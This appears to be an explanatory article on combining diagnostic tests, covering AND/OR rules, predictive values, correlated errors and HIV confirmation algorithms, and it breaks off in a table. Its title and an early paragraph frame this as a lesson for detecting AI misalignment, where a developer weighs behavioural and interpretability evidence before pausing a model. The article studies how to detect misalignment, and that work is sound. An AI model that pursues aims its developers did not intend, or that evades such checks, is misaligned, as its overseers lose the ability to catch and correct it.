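# Serial and Parallel Testing in Medical Diagnosis, Correlated Test Errors, and Lessons for Detecting AI Misalignment

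## Test accuracy and the ways of combining two results

A diagnostic test is any procedure that sorts people into those who appear to have a condition and those who do not. It may be a blood test, a scan or a question during a physical examination. Nearly all tests miss some people who have the condition and flag some who do not, so doctors often use more than one. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of health technology assessments (formal appraisals of medical tests and treatments) from 2009 to 2015, in which 16 of 22 diagnostic pathways contained several tests.

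Two imperfect tests will sometimes disagree, so someone has to decide beforehand how to combine their results. A doctor can act only when both tests are positive, which reduces needless treatment of healthy people, or when either is positive, which makes a missed diagnosis less likely. How well each policy works depends on how accurate the tests are, how common the condition is, and whether the tests tend to be wrong about the same people.

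AI developers could face the same choice. A company might commit to pausing work on a model if it finds evidence that the model is misaligned, meaning that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The evidence could come from what the model says or does, or from interpretability research, which examines the model's internal activations and weights. Either kind of evidence can mislead, so the company would have to decide whether to pause when either one indicates misalignment or only when both do. Doctors and statisticians have studied the medical version of this problem for decades, with the help of measured error rates.

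### Measuring a single test

Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a reference standard, a procedure whose results they treat as true. Suppose 10,000 people take a test and 100 of them have the condition. The test detects 99% of those who have it and correctly clears 98% of those who do not. These two percentages are the minimums that the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for in 2015 from the first assay in an HIV testing sequence, as Fonner, Sands and colleagues (2020) report in *Country adherence to WHO recommendations to improve the quality of HIV diagnosis*.

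| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests positive | 99 | 198 | 297 |
| Tests negative | 1 | 9,702 | 9,703 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four of the standard measures come from reading down the columns:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of those who have the condition who test positive: 99 of 100, or 99%.
- **Specificity** is the share of those without the condition who test negative: 9,702 of 9,900, or 98%.
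- The **false positive rate** is one minus the specificity: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of those tested who have the condition: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

A patient with a positive result needs a figure from the rows instead. The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, here 99 of 297, or 33%. The other 67% are wrong, although the false positive rate is only 2%, because that rate is a share of healthy people and not of positive results. The **negative predictive value** is the share of negative results that are correct, here 9,702 of 9,703, or more than 99.9%.

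The PPV is low because healthy people outnumber the sick by 99 to 1, so the 2% of healthy people who test positive outnumber the 99% of sick people who do. In a group of 10,000 people with a prevalence of 10%, the same test yields 990 true positives and 180 false ones, a PPV of 85%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its PPV falls to about 5%.

The effect of improving a test also depends on which error the manufacturer reduces. At 1% prevalence, perfect sensitivity would add one true positive and leave the PPV at about 34%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 50%. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) make the general point in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* that false positives are the main source of error when a condition is rare, and missed cases when it is common.

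The **likelihood ratio** is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds that the person has the condition. It depends on the test's accuracy, while the prevalence sets the starting odds, here 1 to 99. For a positive result, the ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, or 0.99/0.02 = 49.5. Multiplying the starting odds by 49.5 gives 49.5 to 99, or 1 to 2, which is the same one-in-three chance as in the table. For a negative result, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, which is about 0.01 here, so a negative result divides the odds by about 100.

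Clinicians often get this wrong. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 American primary care practitioners about a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a condition that affects 1 person in 1,000. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that someone with a positive result has the condition was 95%. The correct answer is 2%, since each true positive comes with about 50 false ones. Just over half of the respondents were still in residency, but the median among fully trained physicians was also 95%.

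The same survey gives some idea of where the reasoning fails. Morgan and colleagues described ordinary patients, asked for the probability of disease before and after a test, and worked out the likelihood ratio that each pair of answers implied. One patient was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. For a positive urine culture the median implied ratio was 9, exactly what the published evidence supports. Yet the practitioners put his chance of a urinary tract infection after that result at 80%, when the evidence allows 8.3% at most. They had started from 20%, and the true starting figure was 1% or less. In this case they had judged the test about right and the prevalence badly wrong. (On mammograms and cardiac stress tests many of them misjudged the test as well.)

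### The rule and the timing

Two tests can produce four patterns of results: both positive, both negative, and two kinds of **discordant result**, in which one test is positive and the other negative. A rule for combining the tests assigns each pattern to a final "positive" or "negative". Böttcher and colleagues count 16 such rules, most of them useless. If both tests do better than chance, the only rules worth considering are these:

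- The **AND rule** calls a case positive only if both tests are positive.
- The **OR rule** calls a case positive if either test is positive.
- The remaining option is to rely on one of the tests and ignore the other.

Any other rule lowers sensitivity or specificity without raising the other. The AND rule is also called "believe the negative", because one negative result overrides a positive one, and the OR rule is called "believe the positive".

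Either rule can be used with simultaneous or sequential testing. In simultaneous testing, everyone takes both tests. In sequential testing, the second test comes after the result of the first, and some people never take it. Böttcher and colleagues list COVID-19 antibody surveys that used three of the four combinations of rule and timing, and Ohio State University's veterinary teaching page *Diagnostic Testing in Parallel* describes the fourth.

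| | Simultaneous: everyone takes both tests | Sequential: the first result decides who takes the second |
|---|---|---|
| **AND rule** | Slovenia, nationwide survey | Norrbotten County, Sweden |
| **OR rule** | South Africa, three communities | Ohio State University's herd example: only animals negative on the first test take the second |

The rule for combining two results affects sensitivity and specificity, but whether the tests are run together or in sequence does not. Under the AND rule, a negative first result makes the combined result negative whatever the second test shows. Under the OR rule, a positive first result makes it positive. Sequential testing skips the second test only in these cases, where it could not change the combined result. This assumes that the second test would give the same result whenever the laboratory ran it. If weeks pass between the tests, an infection may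 clear or antibodies may appear, and then the timing does matter.

Sequential testing uses fewer tests than simultaneous testing, but how many fewer depends heavily on the rule. Testing the 10,000 people in the table simultaneously takes 20,000 tests. Sequential testing under the AND rule takes 10,297, because only the 297 people with a positive first result take the second test. Under the OR rule it takes 19,703, only 297 fewer than simultaneous testing. Sequential testing also takes longer, and Böttcher and colleagues note that simultaneous testing may be preferable when each test takes a long time to process. *Evaluation of nine HIV rapid test kits* put the cost of HIV testing in Nigeria at US$0.70 to US$1.90 for sequential testing and US$1.40 to US$3.30 for simultaneous testing. Simultaneous testing costs more because everyone takes two tests, including the 90% of clients who do not have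 HIV.

The terms "serial" and "parallel" can describe how test results are combined or when the tests are done. Most often, "serial" means the AND rule and "parallel" the OR rule. *Diagnostic Test Interpretation Using epiR*, Stevenson and Sergeant's guide to a statistical software package, uses the words this way, as does Ausvet's online calculator, *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*. Others use the words only for timing. Fanshawe and colleagues call testing serial when earlier results decide whether later tests take place, and parallel when every participant takes every test. By that definition, Ohio State University's "parallel" procedure is serial. Mississippi State University Extension's *Principles of Diagnostic Testing Series* combines the two meanings, defining serial testing as tests done one after another that must all be positive.

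"Parallel" can refer to either the OR rule or the timing of the tests. Fonner and colleagues reviewed 91 national HIV testing policies and found some element of parallel testing in nine, which they counted as a major departure from WHO's recommendations. They use "parallel" to mean that both tests are done at the same time. A reader who took it to mean the OR rule could wrongly conclude that nine countries were diagnosing HIV on one positive result out of two. Fonner and colleagues object to simultaneous testing because it costs more and produces more discordant results, since people who would have gone home after a negative first test also get a second. Using AND and OR for the rule, and sequential and simultaneous for the timing, avoids the confusion.

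### Conditional independence

Most calculations about two tests assume **conditional independence**, which means that among people of the same true disease status, one test's result doesn't change the probability of the other's. Among people with the disease, the second test must detect the same share of those the first test caught as of those it missed. Among people without the disease, the second test must give a false positive equally often whether or not the first one did.

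Symptoms can serve as tests, and Böttcher and colleagues give fever and loss of taste as an example of two that may be nearly independent in some viral infections. If they are conditionally independent, infected people with a fever are no more likely to have lost their sense of taste than infected people without a fever.

Their counterexample is a pair of COVID-19 tests. A PCR test detects the virus's genetic material, and an antibody test detects the immune response, which can take weeks to develop. By then the infection may have cleared, and the PCR test will probably be negative. Among people who have had the virus, a positive result on one test can therefore make a positive result on the other less likely. This is an example of **conditional dependence**, which means that two tests err together more or less often than they would by chance.

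Frequent agreement between two tests is not evidence of conditional dependence. Suppose the 10,000 people in the table take a second test, also with 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and the two tests are conditionally independent. The tests will still agree for about 96% of people, mostly because nearly everyone is healthy and tests negative on both. Positive results will also seem strongly linked, since the second test will be positive for 34% of people who tested positive on the first but only 2% of those who tested negative.

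That gap comes entirely from the true status. People with a positive first result include most of those who have the condition, and the second test detects them for the same reason the first did. The gap disappears when people with and without the condition are considered separately. Whatever the first result was, the second test is positive for 99% of people who have the condition and 2% of those who do not. Checking whether two tests err together therefore requires people of known status, with each group examined separately.

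Stevenson and Sergeant give counts for a PCR test and an immunofluorescent antibody test for infectious salmon anaemia, a viral disease of fish. The tests agreed on 677 of 750 fish, or 90%. Among the 574 uninfected fish, the antibody test gave 28 false positives and the PCR test gave 12, and no fish was positive on both. If the errors were independent, the expected number of double false positives would be 0.6, so observing none is consistent with independence, although counts this small cannot rule out a modest dependence.

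Among the 176 infected fish, however, the PCR test missed 4 of the 138 that the antibody test caught (3%) and 9 of the 38 that the antibody test missed (24%). Some infected fish were evidently hard for both tests to detect. The same two tests can therefore be close to independent in one group and clearly dependent in the other, and the 90% agreement does not show either.

Few users of tests have counts like these. Böttcher and colleagues point out that manufacturers typically do not report whether their test errs on the same people as another. Most people who combine two tests therefore assume conditional independence, which can overstate the accuracy of the combination. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) found that when two tests tend to give false positives on the same animals, the AND rule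 is less specific than the standard calculation predicts.

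## What requiring both positives, or accepting either, does to accuracy

If two tests are conditionally independent, multiplication gives the accuracy of their combination. The first test detects a share of the people with the condition equal to its sensitivity, Se₁. The second test detects a share Se₂ of everyone with the condition, and independence means it detects the same share of those the first test caught. Both tests are therefore positive for Se₁ × Se₂ of the people with the condition, which is the sensitivity of the AND rule.

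People without the condition get a false positive under the AND rule only if both tests err. The first test wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp₁ of them, where Sp₁ is its specificity, and the second wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp₂ of those. The combined false positive rate is the product of these two fractions, and the combined specificity is one minus that product.

Under the OR rule, the multiplication applies to the tests' miss rates and specificities, because the rule misses a case only if both tests miss it and clears a healthy person only if both tests are negative.

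| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **AND rule** | Se₁ × Se₂ | 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) |
| **OR rule** | 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) | Sp₁ × Sp₂ |

When two tests are independent, the AND rule multiplies their sensitivities and their false positive rates, so it lowers sensitivity and raises specificity unless one of the tests is already perfect. The OR rule does the reverse. In the earlier example of 10,000 people with a prevalence of 1%, a single test gave 198 false positives and a PPV of 33%. With a second, independent test of the same accuracy, the AND rule gives 4 false positives, still finds 98 of the 100 cases, and has a PPV of 96%. The OR rule finds nearly all the cases but gives 392 false positives and has a PPV of 20%.

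### A COVID-19 example

The trade-off is much worse when the tests miss many cases. In *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) modelled a rapid antigen test, which detects viral proteins within half an hour, combined with a laboratory PCR test. They assumed a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97% for the antigen test, and 90% and 98% for the PCR test.

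Under the AND rule the sensitivity is 0.70 × 0.90, or 63%. The false positive rate is 0.03 × 0.02, or 0.06%, which makes the specificity 99.94%. Under the OR rule the tests miss 0.30 × 0.10 of infections, or 3%, so the sensitivity is 97%, and the specificity is 0.97 × 0.98, or 95.06%. At a prevalence of 20%, which Pokharel and colleagues chose to represent hospital patients, 100,000 people would get these results:

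| | Infections found | Infections missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigen test alone | 14,000 | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| PCR alone | 18,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| AND rule | 12,600 | 7,400 | 48 |
| OR rule | 19,400 | 600 | 3,952 |

The AND rule removes nearly all the false positives, but it misses 37% of infections, while PCR alone misses 10%.

These counts come from a simulation. Its PCR figures come from a meta-analysis, but Pokharel and colleagues assumed the antigen figures and used the same ones for people with and without symptoms. They also assumed that the two tests' errors were independent, because they had no reliable data on how the errors were related. A Cochrane review that they cite put the sensitivity of antigen tests, measured against PCR, at 72% in people with symptoms and 58% in people without. If antigen sensitivity were 58% instead of the assumed 70%, the AND rule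 would detect only 52% of infections.

The other scenario has a prevalence of 0.05%, as in border screening or mass testing of people who feel well, so 50 of the 100,000 people are infected. The AND rule finds about 32 of them and gives 60 false positives. Its PPV is about 34%, so a person who tests positive on both tests is still more likely to be uninfected than infected. The PPV would be only 2% for PCR alone and 1% for the OR rule.

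Likelihood ratios give the same answer more quickly. A positive antigen result multiplies the odds of infection by 0.70/0.03, or about 23, and a positive PCR result multiplies them by 0.90/0.02, or 45. If the tests are conditionally independent, two positives multiply the odds by 1,050. That is strong evidence, but the starting odds were 1 to 1,999, so infection is still less likely than not. A positive result under the OR rule has a likelihood ratio of only about 20, lower than for a positive on either test alone, because many of the people it flags tested positive on one test and negative on the other.

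### The order of the tests

Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so a clinic can run either test first without changing the combined sensitivity or specificity. The order does affect the cost, because with the antigen test first and the AND rule, only people with a positive antigen result need PCR. In the model of Pokharel and colleagues, this takes 16,400 PCR tests at 20% prevalence and 3,034 at 0.05%, while starting with PCR would take 100,000 and reach the same diagnoses. The OR rule again saves much less, because even with the antigen test first it needs 83,600 PCR tests at 20% prevalence and about 97,000 at 0.05%.

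Starting with the quick test also shortens the average wait. Pokharel and colleagues assumed that an antigen result takes 30 minutes and a PCR result takes 24 hours. Under the AND rule, the average time to a final result fell to 4.4 hours at 20% prevalence and 1.2 hours at 0.05%. These averages are low because most people test negative on the antigen test and need no PCR, but people who are classified as infected under the rule wait more than a day.

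When neither test is clearly cheaper, the best order depends on how often each test ends the process. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) includes discomfort and medical risk in the cost of a test. Under the AND rule, the expected cost per person is the cost of the first test plus the cost of the second times the chance that the first is positive. Because a negative result ends the testing, the expected cost is lowest when the test with the lower cost per negative result goes first. Under the OR rule, a positive result ends the testing, so the test with the lower cost per positive result goes first.

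Which test a clinic should run first depends on the rule, as two blood tests for prostate cancer illustrate. One measures the protein human kallikrein 2, with a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 78%. The other measures the proportion of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) that circulates unbound, with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 40%. Böttcher and Felder treat them as equally costly. In a group of men of whom 26% have cancer, the kallikrein test is positive for about 30% and the PSA test for about 68%. Under the AND rule, only men who test positive on the first test need the second, so the clinic should start with kallikrein, which sends about 30 men in 100 to a second test instead of 68. Under the OR rule, only men who test negative on the first test need the second, so it should start with PSA, which sends about 32 in 100 instead of 70.

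### Choosing a rule

The AND and OR rules differ only in how they classify people whose two tests disagree. In the COVID-19 model at 20% prevalence, 6,952 people have a positive PCR and a negative antigen test, and 5,400 of them (78%) are infected. Another 3,752 have a positive antigen test and a negative PCR, and 1,400 of them (37%) are infected. The AND rule classifies both groups as negative and the OR rule classifies both as positive, while PCR alone classifies the first group as positive and the second as negative.

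Which policy is best depends on how bad each error is. Suppose that a missed infection does five times as much harm as a false positive, and ignore the cost of the tests themselves. In units of one false positive, the expected cost per 100,000 people at 20% prevalence is:

- AND rule: 5 × 7,400 + 48 = 37,048
- PCR alone: 5 × 2,000 + 1,600 = 11,600
- OR rule: 5 × 600 + 3,952 = 6,952

At 0.05% prevalence, the ranking reverses under the same five-to-one weighting. The weighted error total is about 152 for the AND rule, 2,024 for PCR alone and 4,945 for the OR rule.

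Repeating the calculation with other weightings gives the range in which each policy causes the least total harm. The figures below are the harm of a missed infection divided by the harm of a false positive.

| Cheapest policy | 20% prevalence | 0.05% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Test nobody, treat everyone as uninfected | below 0.004 | below 1.9 |
| AND rule | 0.004 to 0.29 | 1.9 to 144 |
| PCR alone | 0.29 to 1.7 | 144 to 840 |
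| OR rule | 1.7 to 127 | 840 to about 63,000 |
| Test nobody, treat everyone as infected | above 127 | above about 63,000 |

Böttcher and colleagues recommend the AND rule when a condition is rare and the OR rule when it is common. The table supports this as long as the weighting stays fixed, but in practice the weighting may change with the setting. Pokharel and colleagues write that doctors testing in hospitals want to avoid false positives, while officials screening at borders want to miss as few infections as possible. Those aims favor the AND rule in hospitals, where the infection is common, and the OR rule at borders, where it is rare, which is the reverse of what prevalence alone would suggest.

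In the table, the OR rule would find three or four more infected travelers per 100,000 than PCR alone, but would wrongly flag about 2,900 more healthy ones. That is worth doing only if missing one infected traveler is at least as bad as isolating 840 healthy people. It might be early in an outbreak, in a country with no cases yet, but that is hard to argue once the virus is already spreading inside the country.

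The problem remains when the weights are left unstated. When Somalia's Ministry of Health used the same model to plan its testing, its team looked at predictive values but summarized each option by an error rate, the percentage of all tested people who would get a wrong diagnosis of either kind. This rate counts a missed infection and a false positive as equally bad. In the 0.05% scenario, the AND rule makes about 78 errors per 100,000 people and testing nobody makes 50, so by this measure it would be best not to screen at all.

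The same pair of results can also serve two purposes, depending on the rule used to combine them. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (Gass, 2020) discusses neglected tropical diseases, for which health programs treat whole populations and use surveys to decide when to stop. Gass imagines a single test strip with two markers, one with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity and the other with 80% and 99%. The OR rule would give the strip 99% sensitivity and about 84% specificity, which suits routine monitoring. A program trying to show that an infection has gone would be better served by the AND rule, which would give 76% sensitivity and 99.85% specificity.

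Her figures for lymphatic filariasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, show why a program at that stage would accept the lower sensitivity. A typical survey tests 1,692 children, and treatment continues if more than 20 test positive. With a test of 99% specificity, a district with no infected children would still average 17 positives and have a 19% chance of more than 20. At 99.85% specificity, the expected number of false positives falls to between two and three.

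### When a second test makes the outcome worse

Adding a second test can reduce accuracy, as the COVID-19 figures show. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad and prevalence is 20%, PCR alone makes 3,600 errors per 100,000 people. Adding the antigen test raises the total to 4,552 under the OR rule and 7,448 under the AND rule. Under the AND rule, negative antigen results cancel 1,552 false PCR positives but also 5,400 correct ones.

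Hershey, Cebul and Williams (1986), in *Clinical Guidelines for Using Two Dichotomous Tests*, compared ten strategies for using two tests. The strategies differed in which tests the doctor orders, whether the tests run together or in sequence, and what the doctor does when the results disagree. They derived formulas for the best strategy at each probability of disease. In a 1987 follow-up paper, according to Fanshawe and colleagues, they found that further testing makes the overall result worse for some combinations of prevalence, accuracy, dependence between the tests, and costs.

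If a doctor is free to disregard a second test's result, the only loss is the cost of the test. Accuracy suffers when a rule lets a weak test overturn a strong one. A second test is useful if at least one of its possible results should change what the doctor does. The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating, given the harms of treating a healthy patient and of leaving a sick one untreated. If the patient's probability of disease stays on the same side of that threshold whatever the second test shows, the test cannot improve the decision.

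Böttcher and Felder worked out what this means for the two prostate cancer blood tests, with the small cost of testing included. For a man whose treatment threshold is 26%, the best policy changes as his initial probability of cancer rises:

| Initial probability of cancer | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 12% | Neither test nor treat |
| 12% to 27% | Both tests, AND rule |
| 27% to 44% | PSA test alone |
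| 44% to 63% | Both tests, OR rule |
| Above 63% | Treat without testing |

A German man's ten-year risk of developing prostate cancer reaches only 6.7% at age 75. Böttcher and Felder conclude that men in the general population should take neither test, unless they judge the benefit of a biopsy that finds cancer to be more than ten times the harm of an unnecessary one. A man's chance of having cancer today is presumably lower than his ten-year risk, which would strengthen their conclusion.

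The cost of testing can also make a less accurate option the best one. For bowel cancer, Böttcher and Felder compare a US$19 stool test for blood, a US$649 stool test for blood and altered DNA, and a US$1,400 colonoscopy. Some combination of tests would beat the US$19 test on accuracy alone. But at a 2% probability of cancer, the US$19 test alone is best when the benefit of treating a real cancer is more than 20 times the harm of treating a healthy person. When the benefit is between about 2 and 20 times the harm, they prefer the AND rule with both stool tests.

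Fanshawe and colleagues report results from patients who took the stool test for blood twice. They prefer the OR rule to the AND rule for this test because a missed cancer is the worse error, and the AND rule cannot find any cancer that a single test would miss. But among 1,309 patients with symptoms, the repeat test found no additional cancers and produced 48 additional false positives. Only 10 of the patients had cancer, and the first test had missed just one of them, so the result is weak evidence of how many cancers a repeat test would catch in a larger group.

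### Indeterminate results and three or more tests

Some tests can return an indeterminate result as well as a positive or a negative. For these, Fanshawe and colleagues describe a rule called **believe the extreme**. A clear positive or negative on the first test is final. Only people with an indeterminate result take the second test, and its result is used instead.

Suppose that among infected people the first test is positive for 60%, indeterminate for 30% and negative for 10%, and that the second test has 90% sensitivity. Only people with indeterminate results take the second test, so the combined sensitivity is 60% plus nine-tenths of 30%, or 87%. The rule still misses the 10% who test negative at first, so it works best when the first test's clear results are very reliable and most of its errors would otherwise come from indeterminate results.

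With three tests, the AND rule becomes the **unanimity rule**, which requires every test to be positive. Its sensitivity is the product of the three sensitivities, and its false positive rate is the product of the three false positive rates. The OR rule extends in the same way. A third possibility is the **majority rule**, which calls a case positive if at least two of the three tests are. If the tests are conditionally independent, its sensitivity is

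Se₁Se₂ + Se₁Se₃ + Se₂Se₃ − 2Se₁Se₂Se₃.

The first three terms give the chance that both tests in each pair are positive. A case that is positive on all three tests is counted in all three terms, so the last term removes the two extra counts. Replacing each sensitivity with the corresponding specificity gives the specificity of the majority rule.

The table applies the three rules to identical tests, each with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and to the bowel cancer tests of Böttcher and Felder. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

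| | Three identical tests | Three bowel cancer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive (OR) | 99.9% / 72.9% | 99.8% / 68.9% |
| Majority | 97.2% / 97.2% | 94.8% / 97.0% |
| Unanimity (AND) | 72.9% / 99.9% | 60.7% / 99.9% |

The majority rule can improve both sensitivity and specificity at once, which no rule for two tests can do. Among the bowel cancer tests, the highest individual sensitivity is 93.3% and the highest individual specificity is 96.4%, and the majority rule exceeds both. The third test is necessary only when the first two disagree, which happens for 18% of people when using the identical tests in the table.

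The advantage depends on the three tests being of similar quality. If one test has 95% sensitivity and specificity and the other two have 70%, the majority rule achieves only about 89% on both. The two weak tests override correct results from the strong one too often, so the doctor would do better to use the strong test alone.

There are 256 possible rules for combining the results of three tests, and the best sometimes mixes AND and OR. Böttcher and colleagues searched all 256 for three COVID-19 antigen tests, made by Abbott, Innova and Siemens, with sensitivities of 75%, 68% and 69%. The Siemens test had a median specificity of 100%, so a positive result from it needed no confirmation. One of the best rules was to call a person infected if the Siemens test was positive, or if the Abbott and Innova tests both were. That rule has a sensitivity of about 85%, against 79% for a simple majority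 rule, and both have a false positive rate of 0.003%.

That rate may be too low. The confidence interval for the Siemens specificity extends down to 98%, and at 98% the mixed rule's false positive rate would be about 2%. The calculation also assumes that three tests for the same viral proteins err independently, which Böttcher and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

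## How HIV infection is confirmed

A false HIV diagnosis can put a healthy person on lifelong drug treatment, while a missed infection leaves someone untreated and able to infect others. Health authorities therefore start with a sensitive test and require further evidence before diagnosing anyone. This is the AND rule with sequential testing. Authorities differ over what further evidence to require and what to tell people whose results conflict. Laboratories call a positive result on a single HIV test **reactive** and use "HIV-positive" only for the final diagnosis.

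### The American algorithm

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Association of Public Health Laboratories introduced the current American procedure in 2014, and the CDC updated it in 2018 and 2023. Tsoi, Styer and colleagues (2026), in *HIV Testing*, New York State's guideline, describe three steps:

1. The **antigen/antibody screen** detects antibodies to HIV-1, the common type of the virus, and to HIV-2, a rare type that spreads less easily. It also detects p24, a protein of HIV-1 that appears in the blood before antibodies do. In routine screening, a nonreactive result ends the testing.
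2. The **antibody differentiation assay** follows a reactive screen. It detects only antibodies and gives separate results for HIV-1 and HIV-2. If it is positive, the patient has a diagnosis and should ideally start treatment the same day.
3. The **nucleic acid test** detects the virus's genetic material, RNA. Laboratories use it when the screen is reactive but the differentiation assay is negative or indeterminate. If it finds RNA, the patient has an acute (very recent) infection. If it finds none, doctors generally treat the screen as a false positive.

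These tests become reliable at different times after infection. In people who are not taking preventive drugs, RNA becomes detectable after a median of about 11.5 days, p24 follows, and antibodies come last. The CDC gives these ranges, and a negative result rules out infection only after the end of the range:

| Test | Days from exposure to detection |
|---|---|
| Nucleic acid test | 10 to 33 |
| Laboratory antigen/antibody test | 18 to 45 |
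| Antibody test | 23 to 90 |

A person infected three weeks ago may have enough p24 for a reactive screen but no antibodies for the differentiation assay to detect. An uninfected person with a falsely reactive screen gets the same two results. The RNA test can distinguish the infected person, who needs treatment immediately, from the uninfected person, who needs none.

The algorithm therefore combines the AND and OR rules. A patient is diagnosed with HIV if the screen is reactive and either the differentiation assay or the RNA test is positive. Applying the AND rule to the screen and the differentiation assay, without the RNA test, would miss acute infections, which the differentiation assay cannot detect.

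The RNA test also provides a different kind of evidence, because it measures the virus itself, while antibody tests detect the body's response to it. A person can have antibodies without being infected. Babies carry their mothers' antibodies, and volunteers in HIV vaccine trials may have made their own. Tsoi and colleagues also list pregnancy, lupus, malaria and Epstein-Barr virus infection among the rare causes of false positives. A second antibody test may react to whatever caused a false positive on the first.

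RNA tests can also be wrong. Contaminated samples can cause false positives, and drugs can cause false negatives by suppressing the virus below the level that the test detects. Preventive drugs can also delay the antibody response, so an RNA test and an antibody test can both miss the same infection. Tsoi and colleagues cite detection delays of 4 to 26 weeks for people taking injections of the preventive drug cabotegravir, compared with 1 to 12 weeks for people taking preventive pills.

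Before the current algorithm, American laboratories confirmed a reactive antibody screen with a Western blot, which separates the virus's proteins on a strip and shows which ones the patient's antibodies bind to. The Western blot detects only antibodies, so it is negative in the first weeks of infection. Once screens could detect p24, they began to find infections that a negative Western blot would have wrongly ruled out. According to the University of Washington's teaching material, the 2014 algorithm was meant to diagnose acute infection more accurately, detect HIV-2 better, give fewer indeterminate results and take less time.

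### When a doctor suspects a recent infection

The standard algorithm still misses people infected too recently for the screen to detect. In August 2026, New York State added a recommendation for these cases. If a doctor suspects acute HIV because of a recent high-risk exposure or symptoms such as fever, sore throat and rash, Tsoi and colleagues advise ordering the screen and the RNA test together, without waiting for the screen's result.

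Running the screen and the RNA test together saves time, but more importantly, doctors interpret the results differently. In routine screening, a nonreactive screen is decisive. When doctors suspect acute infection, they can presume HIV and start treatment if the RNA test finds at least 200 copies per milliliter, even if the screen is nonreactive. A lower reading may be a false positive or a very early infection, so they repeat both tests within one to two weeks.

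Doctors have two reasons to accept less evidence of infection in these patients. Their symptoms or exposure make infection more likely before any test, so one strong result can be enough. Missing an infection is also unusually harmful at this stage, because people with acute HIV who do not know they have it transmit the virus at the highest rates, according to the University of Washington.

### A proposal to drop the middle step

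Some laboratory directors think the American algorithm is too complicated to work well in practice. In *A streamlined algorithm for better HIV testing* (2025), Tolan, Heger and Horowitz proposed sending every sample with a reactive screen straight to a nucleic acid test, without the differentiation assay.

They base their argument on internal studies at their own Boston-area institutions. Among patients with a first reactive screen, the differentiation assay was inconclusive for 69% to 84%. Most of these patients were uninfected, as expected where HIV is rare. Between 26% and 29% of the inconclusive results were not followed by a nucleic acid test, so roughly a fifth of all patients with a first reactive screen never got a final answer. When patients did get the nucleic acid test, it could take more than 40 days on average, because many had to come back to give another sample.

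Patients with a positive differentiation assay also need a nucleic acid test, because doctors measure the amount of virus before starting treatment. Tolan and colleagues conclude that the differentiation assay delays the diagnosis without adding much.

The drawback is that a negative RNA test alone would then rule out infection. A small group of people, called HIV controllers, keep the virus at low levels without drugs, and in about a quarter of them the virus may be undetectable. The current algorithm identifies these people by their antibodies, while the shorter one would classify them as false positives. Tolan and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for studies of how often it would happen at a first test. The same error would affect people who do not tell the clinic they are already on treatment, since effective treatment also makes the virus undetectable.

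The proposal would therefore address a large problem, the fifth of patients left without an answer, but it would miss some controllers, though probably few. But much of the delay comes from collecting a second sample, and laboratories could fix that without dropping the differentiation assay. According to Tsoi and colleagues, most laboratories now go directly to the RNA test without a new order or specimen, which weakens the case for the shorter algorithm.

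### England's pathway

England's pregnancy screening program also starts with an antigen/antibody screen, but it confirms a reactive result with two tests at once. Under the *Flowchart for HIV screening and confirmation (accessible version)*, updated in December 2025, the laboratory runs a different antigen/antibody assay and a typing assay, which distinguishes HIV-1 from HIV-2. If both are positive for HIV-1, the laboratory reports the infection. The other patterns lead to different actions:

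| Second antigen/antibody assay | Typing assay | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Inconclusive; repeat the tests in two weeks |
| Positive | Negative | Possible early infection; repeat in two weeks and measure viral RNA |
| Negative | Positive | Highly unusual; consult a reference laboratory |

These actions reflect the order in which the signs of infection appear. Early in an infection, p24 should make both antigen/antibody assays positive before there are antibodies for the typing assay to detect. If only the original screen reacts, a false positive is more likely. If the results are unchanged two weeks later, the laboratory reports no evidence of HIV. A positive typing assay with a negative second antigen/antibody assay fits neither an early infection nor a false positive on the original screen, so the laboratory asks for expert help.

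An American laboratory would not run the second antigen/antibody assay. It would send a specimen with a negative typing assay straight to an RNA test and report one with a positive typing assay as HIV-positive. The English pathway uses RNA only when early infection is a serious possibility. Otherwise it retests after two weeks, because a real infection will usually have produced more antibodies by then and a false reaction will not. This uses fewer RNA tests, but some pregnant women have to wait two weeks with an inconclusive result.

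### WHO's three tests

WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) rely on rapid tests or laboratory immunoassays to diagnose HIV. Rapid tests can use blood from a finger prick and need no refrigeration, so they suit small clinics and sites outside health facilities, where many countries do much of their HIV testing and laboratory tests are impractical. WHO does not recommend nucleic acid tests for diagnosing anyone over 18 months old, and it recommends against the Western blot.

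A diagnosis requires reactive results on three different test products in a row, which is the unanimity rule. Assay 1 should be the most sensitive, because anyone it misses leaves with a negative result. Assays 2 and 3 should be more specific, because they are used to rule out Assay 1's false positives. All three generally detect antibodies, so WHO asks countries to choose products that rarely give false positives on the same specimens.

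What the client hears depends on the pattern of results:

| Assay 1 | Assay 2 | Next result | What the client is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonreactive | Not used | None | HIV-negative |
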